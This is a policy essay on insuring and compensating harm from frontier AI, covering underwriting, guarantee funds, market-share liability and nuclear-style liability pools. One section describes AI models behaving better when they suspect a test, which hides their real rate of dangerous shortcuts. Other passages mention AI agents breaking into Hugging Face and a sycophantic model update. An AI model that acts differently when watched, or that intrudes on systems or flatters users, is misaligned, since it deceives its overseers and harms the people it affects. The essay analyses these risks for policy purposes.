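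Insurers can price a risk well even when data are scarce. Trout describes a 1981 study that worked backwards from nuclear insurers' premiums and found that they implied one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is a reactor-year). The latest government-commissioned estimate was one in 20,000. A 1992 review of the accident record found that the insurers' implied rate was more accurate. However, an insurer that simply charged extra for a danger it didn't understand could have arrived at much the same number.

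By Trout's criteria, there is plenty of carelessness in frontier AI for insurers to correct, but few of the conditions that make insurers good at correcting it. He would create those conditions by law, with a single specialist insurer and strict liability. This answers the critics' point about competitors taking the benefit, but it doesn't remove the problem of the limit, and it still depends on what the insurer can find out about a model.

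### What an underwriter could measure

An underwriter could look at four main kinds of evidence: the developer's training compute and scale of deployment, the capabilities its models show in tests, audits of its security and safety procedures, and past incidents.

Insurers usually set premiums using past incidents, but these are of little use for rare disasters. Over 200 years, a developer with a 1% yearly risk of disaster would cause two on average and one with a 0.5% risk would cause one, which is too small a difference to tell them apart by their records. Smaller incidents and near misses happen more often, but companies have reason to hide them. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore favour reporting rules such as California's SB 53, a 2025 law that makes large AI companies report on their risks and safeguards.

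Records also go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete without help has been doubling about every four months. If that continued through a one-year policy, agents could complete tasks eight times as long at the end as at the start, and claims from two years earlier would involve much weaker systems.

They therefore want insurers to use test results in place of missing loss data, much as cyber insurers pay hackers to test a customer's network. Testers can attack an AI system thousands of times for little money, whereas nuclear insurers can't cause meltdowns to measure how often they happen. Testing works best for deployers. If a company's invoicing agent pays a fraudulent bill in 3% of tests, and a new filter reduces that to 0.5%, the insurer has a good reason to lower the premium.

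Test results also become outdated when the model changes. Weil proposes yearly policies that cover the whole developer, with a new assessment whenever it starts a frontier training run, publicly releases a model's weights, or finds capabilities beyond those already tested. Ordinary updates would need only routine monitoring. That may not be enough, because the 2025 change that made GPT-4o sycophantic was an ordinary update. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so an underwriter would also need access to models at that stage.

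An audit of the developer's procedures probably stays useful for longer, since a company changes its procedures more slowly than its models. Simple checks may find many gaps. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2025 IBM study in which 97% of the companies that had suffered a breach of an AI model or application lacked access controls for their AI systems. This doesn't prove that the controls would have prevented the breaches, but an insurer could reasonably ask for them. Underwriters may not yet be checking closely enough. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey said it had mature governance for autonomous agents.

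### When the model suspects a test

A test score is useful to an insurer only if the model behaves the same way in the test as it does with real customers. A model may behave better when it detects signs that it is being tested.

Suppose a model takes a dangerous shortcut in 10% of real tasks but never does so when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of trials, testers will see the shortcut in only 0.4% of them. An insurer that treated this figure as the real rate would underestimate it by a factor of 25. Running more trials would make the 0.4% estimate more precise but no closer to 10%.

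In the worst case, a model behaves well because it suspects a test, though a model can suspect a test and behave no differently. But an underwriter who can't tell a well-behaved model from one that behaves well when watched has to charge both the same price, so the developer of the safer model loses its discount. Tests of ability are less affected when the model has no reason to hide what it can do, so an insurer may learn more reliably that a model could break into a hospital's network than whether it would.

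### A developer in a race

Even if the insurer offers the right discount, installing the safeguard could cost the developer more than it saves. Anthropic took in about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so a $5 million discount is worth less than an hour and a half of its revenue. Installing the safeguard might delay a new model by weeks while a competitor released its own. The delay wouldn't cost the developer all its revenue in that time, but losing even a small fraction would outweigh the discount.

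A developer in that position would probably take the discounts that were easiest to get. If the insurer rewarded a particular test score, the developer could train its models to score well on that test, which might not make them safer. It would also have reason to keep quiet about near misses, because disclosing them could raise its premium and help someone who later sued it.

Trout argues that even crude premiums would slow the AI race, because a premium that rises with the scale of a company's operations makes expanding more expensive, however careful the company is. They would, but the effect looks small, because a developer as big as Anthropic could easily afford the premium for $2 billion of cover.

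Insurers' safety requirements have a better chance than premiums of making developers safer. If an insurer imposed the same safeguard on every frontier developer, it would delay them all, and none would fall behind the others. Nuclear operators also face pressure from one another, because each has its own reasons to worry about a careless plant. Insurers' requirements depend on the law making cover compulsory, because OpenAI and Anthropic already operate with far less cover than their possible losses, and an insurer that refused them more would not stop them. CSIS argues that, for many American businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited, which may be true of a deployer whose clients want proof of insurance. An American mandate would not automatically reach a developer abroad that releases its model for anyone to download.

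### What the premium leaves out

In the safeguard example, the insurer pays $1 billion of a $30 billion loss, and the other $29 billion has no effect on the premium. More generally, according to an essay in Noema, once damages are large enough to bankrupt a company and exhaust its insurance, the company has no financial reason to avoid causing more harm. Suppose a different safeguard, such as a faster way to shut down runaway agents, would reduce the loss from $30 billion to $5 billion without making the accident less likely. The insurer would still pay $1 billion, so even a perfectly informed insurer would offer no discount.

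The premium also leaves out harm that nobody can trace to the developer. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that if an attacker uses an AI model to find a software flaw and write the code to exploit it, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved. Suppose investigators could identify the developer after only one disaster in four. Its insurer would then expect to pay a quarter as much, and the discount for halving the risk would fall from $5 million to $1.25 million. The discount alone would justify the $50 million safeguard only if the limit were at least $40 billion, which is more than the whole loss. The developer could lower its expected claims by keeping poorer records of what its models do, because victims would find it harder to prove whose model had harmed them.

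## Guarantee funds and harm whose author cannot be found

Compulsory insurance doesn't help a victim who can't show whose model did the damage. Motor insurance has the same problem when a driver hits a cyclist and speeds off before anyone can read the number plate. A guarantee fund can pay the cyclist in that case, and also when the driver is uninsured or the driver's insurer has gone bankrupt.

### Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau

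The Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB), a non-profit company, is Britain's fund for harm caused by uninsured and untraced drivers. According to a UK government impact analysis, any insurer that sells compulsory motor cover must join MIB and pay its levy. MIB works under two agreements with the transport secretary, one for uninsured drivers and one for drivers nobody can identify.

If the victim knows who the driver was, MIB acts much as an insurer would. It has to pay only after the victim has won in court and the driver has failed to pay within seven days, but it often settles sooner to avoid expense and delay. In return, the victim signs over the right to pursue the driver, which MIB uses to try to recover what it paid. If the driver had a policy but the insurer has failed, the victim goes first to the Financial Services Compensation Scheme.

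If the driver has vanished, there is nobody to sue. The agreement that MIB (2017) signed with the government for these cases replaces the court with an investigation:

1. The victim sends in a claim form, normally within three years of an injury, and reports the crash to the police if MIB asks.
2. MIB investigates at its own expense.
3. MIB decides whether the unknown driver would probably have been liable. If so, it works out the compensation as a court would, and reduces it if the victim was partly to blame.
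4. The victim accepts the award or appeals to an arbitrator.

The claim therefore still requires evidence that somebody was at fault. A cyclist found unconscious beside a wrecked bicycle gets nothing if the evidence fits a pothole as well as a careless driver.

MIB is stricter about property. It pays for damage by an unidentified vehicle only if the crash also killed someone or injured someone badly enough to need two nights in hospital or three outpatient visits. It then deducts £400 from each claim and caps the total for the accident, currently at £1.2 million. These limits are meant to prevent fraud, according to MIB's *Notes for guidance Untraced Drivers Agreement dated 28 February 2017*, since anyone with a dented car could blame a driver who never existed. A court recently dismissed a £4 million claim as dishonest after MIB investigated it. A fund for AI would also attract false claims,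 but it could not copy the injury requirement, because an AI agent can empty a bank account without injuring anyone.

MIB also rejects claims from passengers who knew that the car was stolen or uninsured, and from insurers that want to reclaim what they have already paid a victim. It used to reject claims arising from terrorism by uninsured drivers, but MIB and the government dropped that exclusion after vehicle attacks in several European cities (MIB, 2017). The law firm Keoghs warned that the change could be significant for motor insurers. MIB now buys reinsurance against such attacks. This precedent matters for AI because many cases of untraceable harm would probably be deliberate.

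In 2024, MIB received 8,206 new claims involving uninsured drivers and 14,712 involving hit-and-run drivers, according to its *2024 Annual Report and Accounts*. It settled the claims of more than 34,000 people and paid out over £400 million. It recovered £17.8 million, less than 5% of that, from uninsured drivers and its counterparts abroad.

Insurers pay the rest through the levy, which MIB set at £533.1 million for 2026. Each insurer's share depends on its premiums, weighted by type of policy. MIB (2025) counts 56% of the premium on a comprehensive private car policy and 95% on a more basic one. In its worked example, an insurer with about £8 million of premiums owed roughly £238,000, or 3%. Motorists ultimately pay the levy through their own premiums.

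At the end of 2024 MIB expected to pay about £3 billion on claims but held only £236 million in investments. It can do this because it sets each year's levy to cover that year's payments, and no insurer can sell motor cover in Britain without contributing. A fund doesn't have to save in advance if it can rely on a permanent industry to contribute.

MIB also tries to reduce uninsured driving by running the insurance database that the police check and paying for some police operations. Claims involving uninsured drivers have fallen from 25,000 in 2004 to around 9,000 a year, although progress has stalled. TransportXtra's *Record 160,000 uninsured cars seized in the UK* (2026) reports that about 300,000 uninsured cars are still on the road each day.

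Every EU country must now have a similar fund for victims of unidentified or insufficiently insured vehicles. A 1984 directive aimed to protect these victims as effectively as others, according to a legal textbook on i-law, and a 2021 directive extended the funds to victims whose insurer fails. Ireland had already raised compensation for victims of a failed insurer from 65% of their claims to 100% through a 2% levy on motor premiums, according to Marsh's *Ireland* (2018).

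### When one event breaks several insurers

Each US state has a guaranty association for property and liability insurance, which insurers licensed in that state must join. Once a court declares a member insolvent and orders its liquidation, the association takes over the unpaid claims in that state. It usually raises the money afterwards by charging the surviving members in proportion to their premiums, though New York builds up a fund in advance. Members pass much of the cost on to policyholders through higher prices and surcharges, and to taxpayers through tax credits.

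Most associations cap payments at $300,000 or $500,000 per claim, except for claims by injured workers, and many exclude large companies. In the shared-model example, one failure cost 2,000 deployers $10 million each. If all their insurers collapsed and every deployer qualified for $300,000, the associations would pay $600 million of the $20 billion loss, or 3%. The deployers would have to seek the rest from the failed insurers' remaining assets.

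States also limit how much an association can charge its members in a year, commonly to 1% or 2% of their premiums. If insurers in one state collect $20 billion a year in premiums for the relevant types of insurance and the limit is 2%, the association can raise $400 million a year and would need more than seven years to pay $3 billion of claims.

The limit exists to stop one bankruptcy from causing others. It works well when insurers fail one at a time for their own reasons, such as fraud or low prices. If a single disaster bankrupts several of them, claims grow while fewer companies are left to charge, and the survivors have just paid for the same disaster. Hurricane Andrew bankrupted about ten insurers in Florida in 1992. The state's association could not pay the claims out of its ordinary charges, so the legislature allowed an extra one and a local government borrowed several hundred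 million dollars against it. Unlike a hurricane, whose damage is regional, a flaw in a widely used model could exhaust the associations of many states in the same month.

Guarantee associations would pay nothing on many AI policies, because they almost never cover surplus lines insurers, which sell unusual cover without a full state licence. State-licensed insurers had not replaced the AI cover they excluded, so a deployer might buy it from a surplus lines insurer and would then be relying on that company alone.

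### Oil spills from ships nobody can find

Companies that receive oil shipped by sea pay for the guarantee funds that cover tanker spills. Under international treaties, a tanker's owner is liable for a spill without proof of fault, but only up to a limit that depends on the ship's size. If the owner's money and insurance don't cover the damage, victims can turn to the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds). These can bring total compensation for a spill to about $1 billion in countries that have joined the highest tier. IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) puts the compensation they have paid since 1978 at £823 million.

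The IOPC Funds charge every company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year, in any of the 123 member states (IOPC Funds, 2025). The levy for general costs and smaller claims, due in March 2026, was about half a penny per tonne, and three separate levies for large spills added almost two pence per tonne. A refinery that received 10 million tonnes in each of the relevant years would owe roughly £236,000 in all.

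The levy for a large spill depends on how much oil each company received in the year before the spill, so a company can't reduce its bill by importing less afterwards. Any money left over goes back to the contributors. After the *Erika* sank off France in 1999, the funds raised £118 million and later returned £51.2 million.

In February 2021, lumps of tar washed up along Israel's entire Mediterranean coast, and nobody knew which ship they had come from. Members of the IOPC Funds had decided in 2002 that the funds could pay in such cases if the evidence showed that the oil came from a tanker. According to the IOPC Funds' *Record of Decisions of the July 2021 Sessions* (2021), experts concluded that it did because chemical analysis showed that all the samples were crude oil from a single source, and the area had no crude oil platforms or pipelines. The oil's composition also suggested that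 a crew had recently washed out its tanker's tanks and dumped the waste.

Israel's investigators suspected one tanker but lacked the evidence to prove it. IOPC Funds agreed to pay anyway, and several governments asked the funds to keep looking for the ship to recover the money from its owner. About a year later the head of the funds still could not name the ship, according to Lloyd's List's *Israel mystery spill was ‘tank washing not terrorism’, says IOPC head*. Claimants had to prove their losses with invoices or accounts but did not have to identify the ship. Oil companies contributed £7 million.

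The funds have also paid for damage from the barge *Gulfstream*, which capsized off Tobago in 2024 with no insurer and no confirmed owner. Trinidad and Tobago received no oil that counts towards the levy that year, so the money came from companies in other countries.

A system like this can come under strain if too many ships sail without insurance. Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds* reports that in November 2025 several governments worried that the growing fleet of unsafe and uninsured tankers was a financial risk to the funds. Refineries also pay the funds the same rate per tonne whether they hire well-maintained tankers or poorly maintained ones.

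### What Europe proposed for AI

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider similar arrangements for AI, with compulsory insurance for some kinds of robot and a fund for damage that no policy covered. Manufacturers, owners and users who paid into a fund might have had their liability limited in return. A registration number would have linked each robot to its fund. The resolution is better known for suggesting that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they caused. Many lawyers and robotics experts objected, partly because makers could shift liability onto robots that had no money to compensate victims.

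In 2019 a European Commission expert group rejected legal personality for machines. It favoured compulsory insurance where damage was likely to be frequent or severe and the people responsible might be unable to pay. Where governments made insurance compulsory, the group wanted a fund for harm caused by unidentified or uninsured technology, and it offered the EU's motor insurance rules as a model. It also suggested that victims of serious cybercrime might receive public compensation, as victims of violent crime do.

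In October 2020 the Parliament proposed a draft regulation that would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and required them to insure, with compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some other losses. By then it was less supportive of funds. It opposed a permanent EU fund paid for by taxpayers, but encouraged member states to set up temporary funds after an event that harmed many people and cost far more than those limits.

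The AI Liability Directive that the Commission later proposed, and then withdrew, contained neither compulsory insurance nor a fund. It left strict liability and insurance for a later review. Under the Product Liability Directive of 2024, if victims cannot get compensation because those liable are insolvent or cannot be identified, member states may use existing compensation schemes or create new ones, preferably without public money, but they are not required to.

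### When nobody knows whose AI it was

An AI attack is harder to investigate than the tar in Israel was. Laboratories can recognise crude oil by its chemistry, and only a few things could have spilled it there. A computer break-in by an AI agent can use the same stolen password and leave the same traces as one by a person. Many human attackers also use AI for part of the work, such as writing a convincing email, so it may not be clear what counts as an AI loss.

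Suppose, for illustration, that a fund receives 1,000 claims and AI agents caused 300 of them. Its investigators recognise 80% of those but wrongly blame AI for 10% of the others. The fund accepts 240 genuine claims and 70 mistaken ones, so nearly a quarter of the claims it pays were not caused by AI, and 60 victims of AI agents get nothing. A fund could avoid having to decide whether AI was responsible by paying for every large untraced cyber attack, but AI companies would then be paying for ordinary crime.

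The closest case to a hit-and-run is an agent with no known operator, such as one that drains a hospital's accounts from servers someone rented with a stolen card. Hundreds of coordinated actions a minute would suggest an AI agent, though ordinary attack software is fast too. Better evidence would be a copy of the agent's instructions on a server it used, or a record of its requests to a developer's model.

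Those requests could identify the operator. If a developer hosted the model the agent ran on, its logs would contain the agent's activity. But the hospital doesn't know which developer to ask, just as Hugging Face didn't until OpenAI came forward. A fund could ask every developer at once, giving the time of the attack and the addresses involved, and require an answer within days. If no developer found a match, the fund would pay the hospital and charge all the developers.

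Agents could also carry identifiers, like number plates, and a bank might refuse to deal with any agent that had none. Identifiers would help more with careless operators than with criminals, who could steal or forge one or make the agent look like a person. Even with number plates and cameras, Britain had almost twice as many hit-and-run claims as claims involving uninsured drivers in 2024.

**Stolen weights.** Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model on other machines. The developer then has no logs of its use, and the thief can remove any identifier. Investigators may still recognise the model by its style, or by a secret answer that the developer trained it to give to a particular question. But they first have to find a copy they can question, and further training by the thief may make the model harder to recognise.

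When a stolen model causes damage, the fund could charge its developer rather than the whole industry. The Motor Insurers' Bureau has a similar rule, Article 75. According to a letter in Insurance Times, it can make an insurer pay an uninsured claim from its own funds even when the insurer owes nothing under the policy or the Road Traffic Act. Charging the developer would give it a strong reason to guard its weights. But it would be harsh if a foreign intelligence service had carried out the theft, since few companies could prevent that, so a fixed limit on the developer's share would be reasonable.

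Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Investigators might establish which open-weight model an attacker used and still not know who the attacker was, because thousands of people have the same file. Identifiers and logs help only if the person running the model leaves them on.

A levy on AI revenue would largely miss these developers, because many earn little or nothing from the models they give away, and some are in countries that would not enforce it. An alternative is to follow the oil funds, which collect from companies that receive the cargo, wherever the ship is registered. An AI fund might collect from cloud companies that rent out computing power, or from buyers of advanced chips. Such a levy would be easier to collect, but it would also fall on people who use the same chips for weather forecasts and drug research, and it would miss machines that an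 attacker already owned in a country outside the scheme.

When several models cause harm together, investigators may know every model involved and still be unable to say how much each contributed. One company's model might find a software flaw, another's might write the code to exploit it, and an open-weight model might carry out the attack. Or purchasing agents from five companies might react to one another's prices until a small supplier went bankrupt. In the purchasing case, investigators would also have to rule out an ordinary fall in demand as the cause.

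Logs would help most in cases like these, because records with accurate times could show which agent acted first and what the others did in response. The 2019 expert group wanted producers to build logging into their technology, and courts to presume the missing fact against a producer whose records were absent. If suppliers had cooperated to provide a single system, and the victim could show that one of its parts had caused the harm but not which, the group would have made them all liable for the whole. That rule would not reach five companies whose agents had merely met in a market. A fund could pay the supplier first and divide the cost afterwards. (Developers could also agree in advance to share liability through a pool.)

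### Liability by market share

Even without a fund, courts have sometimes let victims recover damages when they could not identify the company that harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, Judith Sindell blamed her tumours on DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriages, which her mother had taken while pregnant with her. About 200 companies had made the drug, and Sindell could not find out whose pills her mother had taken. The California Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that she could sue manufacturers with a substantial share of the market, and that each would owe damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made those pills.

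If a victim with $10 million of damage sued three AI developers with 40%, 30% and 20% of the market, they would owe $4 million, $3 million and $2 million. The victim would not recover the last $1 million, because the same court decided in 1988 that defendants don't have to cover the shares of absent companies.

The comparison with AI is weak in some important ways. The companies all sold DES to the same formula, so their pills were equally dangerous and market share was a fair guide to how much harm each had done. AI models differ in what they can do and how easily someone can misuse them. New York's highest court refused to apply market-share liability to handguns in 2001, partly because the guns and the ways companies marketed them differed. It would be hard to persuade a court that AI models are more alike than handguns. A claimant would still have to show that the models were defective,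 whereas a fund could pay for a listed kind of harm without proof of a defect.

The escape clause in *Sindell* may be the part most worth copying. A developer with complete logs could show that none of its models had taken part in an attack and pay nothing towards that claim, which would give developers a good reason to keep records and search them honestly. But the remaining companies would have to cover a larger share, and a developer of open-weight models could rarely prove that nobody had used its model. New York's court did not allow this defence when it adopted market-share liability for DES in 1989. It made each company pay according to its share of the national market, as a measure of the risk it had created for everyone.

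### What a levy would cost, and who would pay for whom

Suppose AI companies earn $200 billion a year between them, and untraced AI agents cause $5 billion of damage. (Both figures are assumptions.) A levy on revenue to pay for it would be:

$5 billion ÷ $200 billion = 2.5%

A company with $40 billion of revenue would owe $1 billion. The industry could probably pay such a levy once, but it might not be able to cover a larger loss or one that frightened customers away. If the fund could charge at most 2% a year, like many US guaranty associations, it could raise no more than $4 billion a year.

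| Untraced loss | Levy on $200bn of revenue | Levy if revenue falls to $120bn | Years to pay at 2% of $200bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1 |
| $5bn | 2.5% | 4.2% | 2 |
| $20bn | 10% | 16.7% | 5 |

The fund could borrow against future levies and pay victims at once, as Florida did after Hurricane Andrew. It could also follow the oil funds and base the levy on companies' revenue before the disaster, so that they couldn't avoid it by selling the business. Neither method would help much if the disaster had ruined the companies that owed the money.

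A flat levy also does little to make anyone more careful. If four developers have $50 billion of revenue each, each pays $1.25 billion towards the $5 billion loss, even when one careless developer's models caused nearly all of it. The three careful ones pay $3.75 billion between them. A safeguard that costs one developer $100 million and prevents $200 million of untraced damage is worth installing for society as a whole. But a developer with a quarter of the market saves only $50 million on its levy, so it leaves the safeguard out. A developer with 1% of the market would save $2 million.

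Like an insurance premium, the levy could also reward a developer for keeping poor records. If investigators prove that its model caused $1 billion of damage, the developer owes the whole amount. If they can't, the fund pays and the developer's share of the cost is $250 million, which leaves it $750 million better off.

Strong powers to recover money would reduce this advantage. MIB pursues uninsured drivers for repayment, and it is now asking for the right to recover from manufacturers when a vehicle fault caused the crash. An AI fund would need the same right against any developer or operator it identified later, and that right would have to override any contractual cap on liability. MIB's record suggests that the fund wouldn't collect much from individual criminals, but a developer with billions in revenue is easier to find and has more to lose.

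The fund could also charge developers different rates. MIB already varies its levy by type of policy, though not by how carefully each insurer's customers drive. Setting rates by how dangerous each model is would require knowledge that underwriters lack. It would be simpler to give a discount for things an inspector can check, such as whether a developer keeps searchable logs for a year, answers the fund's questions within a day and protects its model weights from theft. A developer could earn the whole discount and still release a dangerous model, but investigators would have a better chance of tracing the model to its developer.

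## Pools in which an industry insures itself

A guarantee fund charges an industry for harm that nobody else will pay for. American nuclear power companies have accepted a heavier obligation. If one reactor does more damage than its own insurance covers, the owner of every large reactor must pay part of the rest. Several proposals would make frontier AI developers pay for one another's damage in a similar way.

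### The Price-Anderson Act, layer by layer

When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, private insurers could offer only $60 million of cover for a reactor accident, and power companies and their suppliers were unwilling to build reactors while facing unlimited claims. The Act therefore committed the government to pay the next $500 million and capped total liability at $560 million. The current version has three layers.

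**Private insurance.** Each US reactor site must have $500 million of liability cover, the most that insurers will sell. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, provides all of it. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, sites with one reactor paid an average of $1.1 million for this cover in 2025, about 0.2% of the limit. The insurers Trout spoke to wanted 6% to 10% for catastrophe cover on an AI developer, at least 27 times the nuclear rate.

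**Retrospective premiums.** These are payments that members of a scheme owe only after a loss has happened. If an accident causes more than $500 million of damage, the owners share the excess equally, up to about $158 million for each reactor. The scheme covers 95 reactors:

95 × $158 million ≈ $15 billion

A 5% surcharge can raise the maximum to $165.9 million per reactor. With the private layer, this brings the total available for one accident to $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Trout and colleagues put the second layer at about $13 billion, its approximate size before an inflation adjustment raised the maximum from $131 million per reactor to $158 million (Morgan Lewis, *Large Increases to Price-Anderson Act Secondary Layer Protection in Inflation Adjustments*, 2023).

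**Congress.** The owners owe nothing above $16.3 billion. The Act commits Congress to review the accident and decide whether to provide more, but doesn't specify a funding source.

The second layer dates from 1975, when Congress set it at $5 million per reactor. Each new reactor reduced what the government might have to pay. By November 1982 there were 80 large reactors, so the owners' layer came to $400 million. With $160 million of private insurance, that reached the $560 million limit, and the government's original promise lapsed for large reactors. An AI scheme could also start with a government promise that shrinks as the industry becomes able to replace it.

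Retrospective premiums also deal cheaply with the timing problem that Jaffee and Russell identified, which is that an insurer needs enough money for a disaster from the first day. At the 8% return assumed earlier, investors would charge $1.2 billion a year to keep $15 billion ready. The reactor owners set no money aside for the second layer, which is their promise to find the money later, although the NRC writes that it "contains" about $15 billion.

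The scheme therefore depends on what reactor owners can afford. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so the whole industry would provide at most about $2.3 billion a year, and victims of the worst accidents could wait more than six years for the full amount. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report to Congress written for the NRC, estimated that owners could afford $20 million to $50 million per reactor per year. Small companies and those with several reactors might be unable to pay more.

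### One company to claim from

The Act channels liability to the reactor's operator. If a supplier's faulty valve causes an accident, victims can claim from the operator without working out who made the valve, and the operator's cover also protects the supplier. After the most serious releases of radioactive material, the operator gives up most of its legal defences. Victims then have to prove their injury or damage, its cost, and that the radioactive material caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

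All other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents because the Act already covers them. No such scheme exists for people who lose cover under the new AI exclusions.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposed adapting this system to AI. Frontier developers would be strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. Nobody else would be liable to the victims, and developers would have to carry insurance.

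This reverses the roles in the nuclear system. A reactor's operator runs a machine that another company designed, so it is more like a deployer than a developer, and the Act protects the designer. The reversal makes sense because frontier developers are few and usually much richer than their customers, and because the developer often controls the system a model runs on when customers use it over the internet. But deployers who know the developer will pay have less reason to be careful. Trout and colleagues note that under exclusive liability the company that pays victims can generally still seek the money from others. For AI, that right would have to hold even if the developer had signed it away in a contract.

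### What happened after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area. Insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families, some of whom returned what they hadn't spent. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses.

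The insurers paid about $71 million, of which $42 million was compensation and $29 million was expenses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. The emergency payments were fast, but the legal costs were high for an accident that caused no detectable health effects.

The whole sum came from the first layer. No American reactor accident has cost enough to reach the second, so the owners have never had to pay retrospective premiums under the Act. The proposals for AI borrow most from this untested second layer.

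### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics of the Act call the liability limit a subsidy, because reactor owners don't have to insure against the full cost of the worst accidents. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. Three reactors released radioactive material, and since the American limit applies to each reactor, the limit for a similar accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion.

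Plant owners' estimates of off-site damage from their worst accident range from about $6 billion to $56.8 billion, according to Arceneaux and colleagues. The pool could cover the lower figure in full but would leave $40.5 billion of the higher one unpaid.

The value of the subsidy depends on how likely such an accident is. Suppose every serious accident left $40.5 billion unpaid. At the official rate from the early 1980s, one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, the subsidy would be worth about $2 million per reactor per year. At the insurers' rate of one in 400, it would be worth about $100 million. Both figures are illustrative and far too high, because most serious accidents would cost much less than the worst one. They differ by a factor of 50 because the estimated accident rates do, and for AI there is no official estimate at all.

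Supporters answer that victims get a dependable source of money, perhaps sooner than through ordinary lawsuits, at little cost to taxpayers. Trout and colleagues add that the government has made a modest profit on the scheme. Reactor builders and suppliers told Congress that they would probably leave the industry if their liability were not limited. That argument is much weaker for AI, since developers are already spending enormous sums without a limit. Congress could therefore ask them for more in return for a cap than it asked of the nuclear industry in 1957.

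### How reactor owners watch one another

Cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what the insurers paid for claims from the public. The NRC now requires owners to have at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilising and decontaminating their own sites. They can buy it only from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that belongs to them and can ask them for more money after a large loss. Each owner therefore has a financial interest in how the others run their plants.

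In 1979 the owners also set up an inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams include engineers on loan from other plants, who know where a tired or hurried colleague might cut corners. The institute grades each plant and shows chief executives how theirs compares. A poor grade can raise the plant's NEIL premium, and an owner that lost its NEIL cover would struggle to meet the NRC's insurance requirement.

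Trout and colleagues consider NEIL critical to the industry's self-regulation, and write that mutuals have the best record of combining effective private oversight with sustainable insurance. The accident record is consistent with this. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1979 without another meltdown, whereas a rate of one serious accident per 400 reactor-years would have produced about ten. Either the plants became much safer or the insurers had overestimated the danger.

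If the plants did become safer, the NRC deserves some of the credit, because it tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Peer pressure may also need the backing of a regulator. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the company that ran it replaced its top managers only after the NRC learned that operators had slept on duty and shut the plant down in 1987.

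Nuclear plant owners also have a reason to be careful that AI developers lack. A meltdown destroys the owner's reactor, which is worth billions of dollars, whereas a developer whose AI model breaks into a hospital's network still has the model.

### A mutual for AI developers

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, who all work for AIUC, propose a similar insurer for frontier AI companies. The mutual would enforce safety standards, review its members' incidents and pay for shared safety research.

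One argument for a mutual is that courts are a poor way to learn from accidents. They are slow, and most lawsuits settle without an expert investigation of what went wrong. After the Hugging Face break-in, Delangue had to ask OpenAI publicly for the full record of what its agents had done. A mutual could require its members, as a condition of cover, to hand over such records, at least to its own investigators.

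Ordinary insurers and reinsurers would contribute expertise, as they do at NEIL, but Trout and colleagues expect most of the money to come from the developers and, for the largest losses, from investors or the government.

Nothing in this plan would make a developer join, and a company that considers itself safer than its rivals has little reason to share their losses. Trout's proposed insurance mandate would put pressure on developers to join.

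### Paying a bankrupt rival's bill

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe that cost more than it could pay, the law would require all the other frontier developers to cover the rest. Friedman bases the proposal on guaranty associations, which collect from surviving insurers when one fails.

Each of the other developers would pay in proportion to its own riskiness, which a formula would estimate from measures such as computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its AI revenue. The US agency that insures bank deposits uses similar formulas to set what banks pay. But Friedman also warns that a safety rule based on a fixed number of parameters could miss smaller models that become dangerous. The proposed formula could miss them too.

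Friedman would normally make other developers pay only once the developer at fault had run out of money. That developer would still stand to lose everything, so it would keep whatever reason it had to be careful. Friedman sees one drawback: the bankrupt company might have been close to a safety breakthrough, or a less scrupulous competitor might buy its technology. The law could instead start the shared payments at a fixed sum, or let an official decide when they start. The other developers' payments could then be loans that the company at fault had to repay.

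Suppose that one of five developers causes a $15 billion loss and, for simplicity, that the other four pay equal shares in each case.

| How the members divide $15bn | Developer at fault pays | Each of the other four pays |
|---|---|---|
| All five pay equally | $3bn | $3bn |
| All five owe equally, but the one at fault is bankrupt and has nothing left | $0 | $3.75bn |
| The one at fault first pays everything it has, $5bn | $5bn | $2.5bn |

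Like a flat levy, the equal split gives a developer that could have paid the whole sum less reason to prevent the loss. If the developer has a 1% chance each year of causing the loss, a safeguard that halves that chance saves $75 million a year in expected damage. The developer gets only a fifth of that saving, $15 million, so it won't spend $50 million on the safeguard.

In the last row, the developer at fault can lose only $5 billion, so the safeguard is worth $25 million a year to it and $12.5 million to each of the other four. Together, the five still save $75 million a year, so they would gain by making the developer install the safeguard or by paying for it themselves. Friedman applies the same logic to moral hazard, arguing that if sharing losses made one company more reckless, its rivals would have more reason to rein it in.

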